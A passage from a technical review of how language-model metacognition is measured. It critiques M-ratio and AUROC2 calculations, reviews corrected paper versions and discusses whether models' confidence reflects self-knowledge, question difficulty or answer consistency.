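The implied and reported values agree to within 0.01, so this "d'" is AUROC2 in different units. By contrast, GPT-5's real d' of 2.31 on task B would imply an AUROC2 of 0.95, but the measured value was 0.73. The "d'" in version 1 also doesn't measure how well a model answers questions, since the most accurate model has the lowest value. Version 1 described Mistral as the best at the task and the worst at monitoring itself. But Mistral's two distributions also differed the most in spread, which could lower its ratio by itself.

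M-ratios calculated the same way were erratic in a follow-up experiment. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions in two number formats, 16-bit and a compressed format that saves memory. Of four subject areas, arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest at 16 bits (1.54). The areas' ranking by M-ratio in one format did not predict their ranking in the other, but their ranking by AUROC2 was the same in both.

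Cacioli attributes the instability to division by d', which changed by different amounts in different subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because in arts and literature meta-d' itself rose from 0.54 to 0.86, although AUROC2 fell slightly from 0.71 to 0.68. All eight values of d' were also below 1, where the ratio is unreliable even in a proper two-choice task, and each subject had fewer than 1,000 questions. The experiment is a good reason to distrust M-ratios calculated this way, but it does not show that M-ratios from two-choice tasks are equally unstable.

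### The replacement measure and its correction

Version 2 of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* dropped the M-ratio because d' and meta-d' came from the same table. Its replacement comes from information theory. If R records whether an answer is right and C is the confidence value, the measure is

$$\frac{I(C;R)}{H(R)} = \frac{H(R)-H(R\mid C)}{H(R)}$$

H(R), the entropy of correctness, is an observer's uncertainty about whether an answer is right when they know only the model's accuracy. H(R | C) is the uncertainty that remains once they also see the confidence value. The difference, I(C;R), is the mutual information of confidence and correctness. The measure is the share of H(R) that confidence removes. It is 0 if the model gives every answer the same confidence and 1 if its confidence identifies every error.

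Version 2 also reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Version 3, dated 30 July 2026, withdrew this finding after Cacioli discovered that the automatic scorer had marked down longer answers. In version 1, the scorer accepted an exact match with a listed answer or a text similarity of at least 0.85. It would reject "The capital is Canberra" if the listed answer was "Canberra", because their similarity is about 0.52. A model that often answered in full sentences could lose marks for correct answers, which would distort both its measured accuracy and the apparent quality of its confidence.

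The corrected values run from 0.151 to 0.300. A model that is right half the time and uses two confidence levels equally often would score 0.151 if about 73% of its high-confidence answers and 27% of its low-confidence answers were right, and 0.300 if those figures were 81% and 19%. The rank correlation between the corrected scores and accuracy is −0.80 on one dataset and 0.00 on the other. With only four models, a third of all possible rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction, so neither result establishes a relationship. Some sentences in version 3 still describe version 2's results, so the corrected tables are more reliable than the text.

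The new measure is sound for open-ended questions, but it doesn't adjust for how much evidence the model had about each answer, as the M-ratio was designed to do. Dividing by the entropy of correctness adjusts only for the proportion of right answers. The two ideal observers described earlier both have an M-ratio of 1, but they score 0.13 and 0.04 on the new measure. It measures metacognitive sensitivity, so differences between models can still come from type 1 performance.

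The four models' log-probabilities were also useful for selective prediction, where a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. In the corrected results, accuracy rose by 17 to 26 percentage points when each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Version 1 had also argued that the M-ratio was a better guide than AUROC2 for choosing a model, because Gemma reached 77.4% accuracy at 50% coverage and Mistral only 70.7%. But in version 1's figures, Gemma's accuracy on all questions was 60.0% and Mistral's was 42.7%. Mistral therefore gained more from abstaining, as its higher AUROC2 would suggest, and Gemma's advantage came from being more accurate to begin with.

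The withdrawn results still appear in the July 2026 review by Liu and colleagues, which repeats version 1's M-ratios and its claim that AUROC2 and the M-ratio rank the models in opposite orders. The review also repeats the suggestion, based on the same invalid ratio, that training a model to follow instructions harms its metacognitive efficiency in science. One passage mistakenly attributes the M-ratios of 0.85 to 1.05 to Wang and colleagues.

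### The effect of the confidence scale

The same objection applies to Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, a study of how the scale offered to a model affects its stated confidence. They tested six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and reported M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92. Their formulas for d' and meta-d' are both of the form

$$z\big(P(\text{confidence}>t\mid\text{right})\big)-z\big(P(\text{confidence}>t\mid\text{wrong})\big)$$

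The two can differ only because of the choice of cut-off, t, and the adjustments made for it. Neither measures type 1 performance separately from confidence. GPT-5.2's 0.92 and Qwen3-30B's 0.62 are therefore not clear measures of efficiency, and they are not comparable with Servajean and Servajean's ratios.

The findings about the ratings themselves do not depend on the ratio. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, each model gave one of its three most common values in 78% to 92% of its answers. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, so many right and wrong answers shared a rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

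Dai and Wang then varied the scale. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so a comparison within a model is fair even though the M-ratio is not valid. The value they call meta-d' can serve here as a simple measure of the separation between right and wrong answers. Averaged over seven models (the six main ones and Llama-3-8B-Instruct), it was 1.51 on the 0–100 scale and 1.59 on a 0–20 scale. Every model improved modestly on the 0–20 scale, with GPT-5.2 gaining 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14). A 0–5 scale did worse than either. Raising the lower end of the 0–100 scale to 60 reduced GPT-5.2's meta-d' from 1.84 to 1.38, because the models kept choosing values near the top.

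The advantage of the 0–20 scale could depend partly on the cut-off. Dai and Wang count a rating as high if it lies above 90% or 95% of the range, which on the 0–20 scale leaves only the top two values or the top one. Using AUROC2 would avoid the need to choose a cut-off. The 0–20 scale also lowered the ECE of all six main models. ECE does not depend on the cut-off, but a lower ECE is evidence of better calibration, not better separation.

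## What the scores show about self-knowledge

AUROC2 and the M-ratio describe a pattern in a model's confidence ratings, but not what the ratings are based on. The model may be using information about what it knows, or its confidence may follow something that tends to accompany right answers, such as an easy question, a fluent answer or agreement among repeated answers.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

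*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models in two ways. In the first, the model answered a question and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. In the second, the researchers trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would be right. When trained only on trivia, the largest model made predictions with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on story completion. (AUROC is the same measure as AUROC2, applied here to how well the predictions separate questions the model usually gets right from those it does not.) Calibration was often poor on tasks other than trivia.

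Kadavath and colleagues warned that the model might have learned how hard a question is in general, not whether it knows the answer. To check, they compared two models with different training data on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model predicted a higher chance of success on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right, by 5.5 percentage points for one model and 6.8 for the other. The predictions therefore contained only a little information specific to each model.

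Later researchers asked whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Accuracy is a weak test here because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do equally well. But in their other tests, Xiao and colleagues also found little or no advantage for a model predicting its own success.

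*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Models tend to get the same questions right, so one model's difficulty with a question is a good guide to another's. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models as they read each question, and predicted each model's success from either its own activations or those of another model, the observer. Over all questions, a model's own activations did no better than the best observer's in most cases. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations did better, closing about 5% of the gap between the best observer and a perfect score. In mathematics they had no advantage. Even the 5% may overstate what a model's own activations add, because on these questions any information an observer has about its own success makes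 its predictions about the other model worse.

A classifier can also use shortcuts other than difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that it can learn to predict success whenever a question offers only two options, or failure whenever the question is about history.

### Commitment and consistency

A confidence rating might also reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It learned only afterward that it could either abstain or commit to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user.

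The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens showed no reliable difference between the two.

Some of the gap could arise because a model commits whenever its confidence passes a threshold. Confidence would then predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that did not reason at length and removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concluded that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer. But the same random errors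 may affect both the rating and the decision, which would be a simpler explanation of the result.

Internal measurements show the same imbalance. Kumaran trained classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Stated confidence may therefore reflect a real internal state without being a good guide to whether the answer is correct. What produces that state is unknown. People's confidence depends partly on how fluently an answer comes to them, and Kumaran leaves open whether language models have an equivalent.

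A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained 10 open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which measures how far the model's probabilities are concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

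$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option gets all the probability.

Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on question categories left out of the training. Some of the gain may come from a change in method, because the researchers read the trained confidence from the model's activations rather than its text. The correlation also varied by subject, as in the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

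| Training and test subject | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new topics. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or general science, their confidence tracked how consistently they chose the same answer. The same was true of models trained on those subjects and tested on arithmetic. This suggests that closeness to the training data matters more than the subject. On questions unlike their training data, the models were often highly confident when they reliably chose the same wrong option.

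Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because it draws on a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to "third-person" knowledge, which an observer could acquire from the model's record. But consistency does not require the model to monitor itself. Wang and colleagues got their highest DMC scores from repeated sampling, in which the analyst, rather than the model, measures how well the answers agree. Those scores show that stable answers are more often right, but they do not show that the model knows which of its answers are stable.

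### Whether models act on their confidence

A model would give better evidence of monitoring if it used information about its own uncertainty to make decisions. Ackerman (2025) tested for this in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* by adapting methods from research on animals, without asking models for confidence ratings.

In the first test, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. A model with usable information about its own knowledge should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong. After Ackerman controlled for surface signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between choosing to answer and having answered correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced earlier correctness with the uncertainty in the model's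 answer probabilities. Surface signs of difficulty often predicted the choice equally well or better. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

In the second test, Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict its own answer should avoid that answer. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to choose again, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. Random guessing and similar strategies could not explain the results of three OpenAI models. Newer models generally did better on both tests. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

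In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave it the same questions with the option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from token probabilities, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. They then intervened on confidence directly by altering the activations of a different model, Gemma 3 27B, to push it towards low or high confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

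The experiment shows that an internal signal related to confidence affects the model's behaviour. The signal may also include a direct inclination to abstain, because the researchers derived it from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. It was a poor guide to which answers were right. When abstention rose from 7.0% to 66.5%, accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. Kumaran and colleagues also found no sign that the model's decisions drew on "privileged access to answer correctness" beyond its confidence.

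How useful a model's confidence is also depends on why the model lacks an answer. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares models weakened in different ways, including smaller size, shortened reasoning and damaged memory. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, and partial or outdated memory caused more overconfidence than complete ignorance. These results support treating metacognition and accuracy as partly separate, although overconfidence is a failure of calibration rather than sensitivity.

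### Two standards for self-knowledge

On a functional view, a model has metacognition if its confidence functions as confidence should. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define metacognition without requiring a particular mechanism. Cacioli's gains from selective prediction would therefore count in a model's favour whatever produced them. Research on people can also be used to support the functional view. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their answers more closely than the accuracy of those answers. If relying on consistency rules out self-knowledge in models, it may rule out much of it in people too.

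A stricter view of self-knowledge requires privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test in which a model must report its state more accurately than another model with the same external information. Models asked to judge the temperature setting used to generate a text did no better on their own text than on another model's. By contrast, *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, calls the results mixed.

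The outcome of such a test depends on what the observer is allowed to use. An observer can discover a model's consistency by sampling many answers, but the model might detect it in a single pass. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a version of the test that allows the observer no more computation than the model uses. A model that tracks its own consistency might pass that version, but showing this would require comparing it with an outside predictor.

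Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including tasks nobody regards as introspection, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They also require the model to represent those states as its own, for example as "my answer was produced by guessing". They accept that researchers can define metacognition functionally, but deny that meeting such a definition shows that a model has metacognition in this stronger sense.

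A high M-ratio cannot settle the dispute. The ideal observer of signal detection theory scores 1 without needing to represent its own states. Confidence ratings can also score well without using any information about the model's state. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that lower confidence on questions that seem difficult can improve reliability without any self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-choice questions without bias towards either answer, and gets 95% of the easy half and 55% of the hard half right. An outsider assigns the confidence ratings, knowing only whether each question is easy or hard.

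| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, 95% confidence | 475 | 25 |
| Hard questions, 55% confidence | 275 | 225 |

Calibration is perfect and AUROC2 is 0.77. The model's overall accuracy of 75% gives a d' of 1.35, while an ideal observer would need a d' of about 2.45 to produce these ratings, so the M-ratio is about 1.8. A low M-ratio would not be decisive evidence against privileged access either, since a model could have that access and lose the information when converting it into a rating.

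### Ranking answers and reading probabilities

The outsider's ratings would still be useful. A person who checked only the answers to hard questions would review half of the total and find 90% of the errors. For this purpose only the ranking of the answers matters, so AUROC2 on the kind of question the user asks is more relevant than ECE or the M-ratio.

Calibration matters when someone acts on the stated confidence itself, for instance by accepting any answer rated at least 95%. But Kadavath and colleagues found that good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

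The source of the ratings matters when the questions change. Ratings that depend on topic can fail on a new topic, and ratings that depend on consistency will miss errors that the model makes every time. A sample of checked answers from the new setting can reveal both problems and help correct the first. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the past results of eight other models and moved it to a new dataset. After they adjusted its probabilities using 5% of that dataset, it was as well calibrated as a predictor trained on the new dataset from the start.
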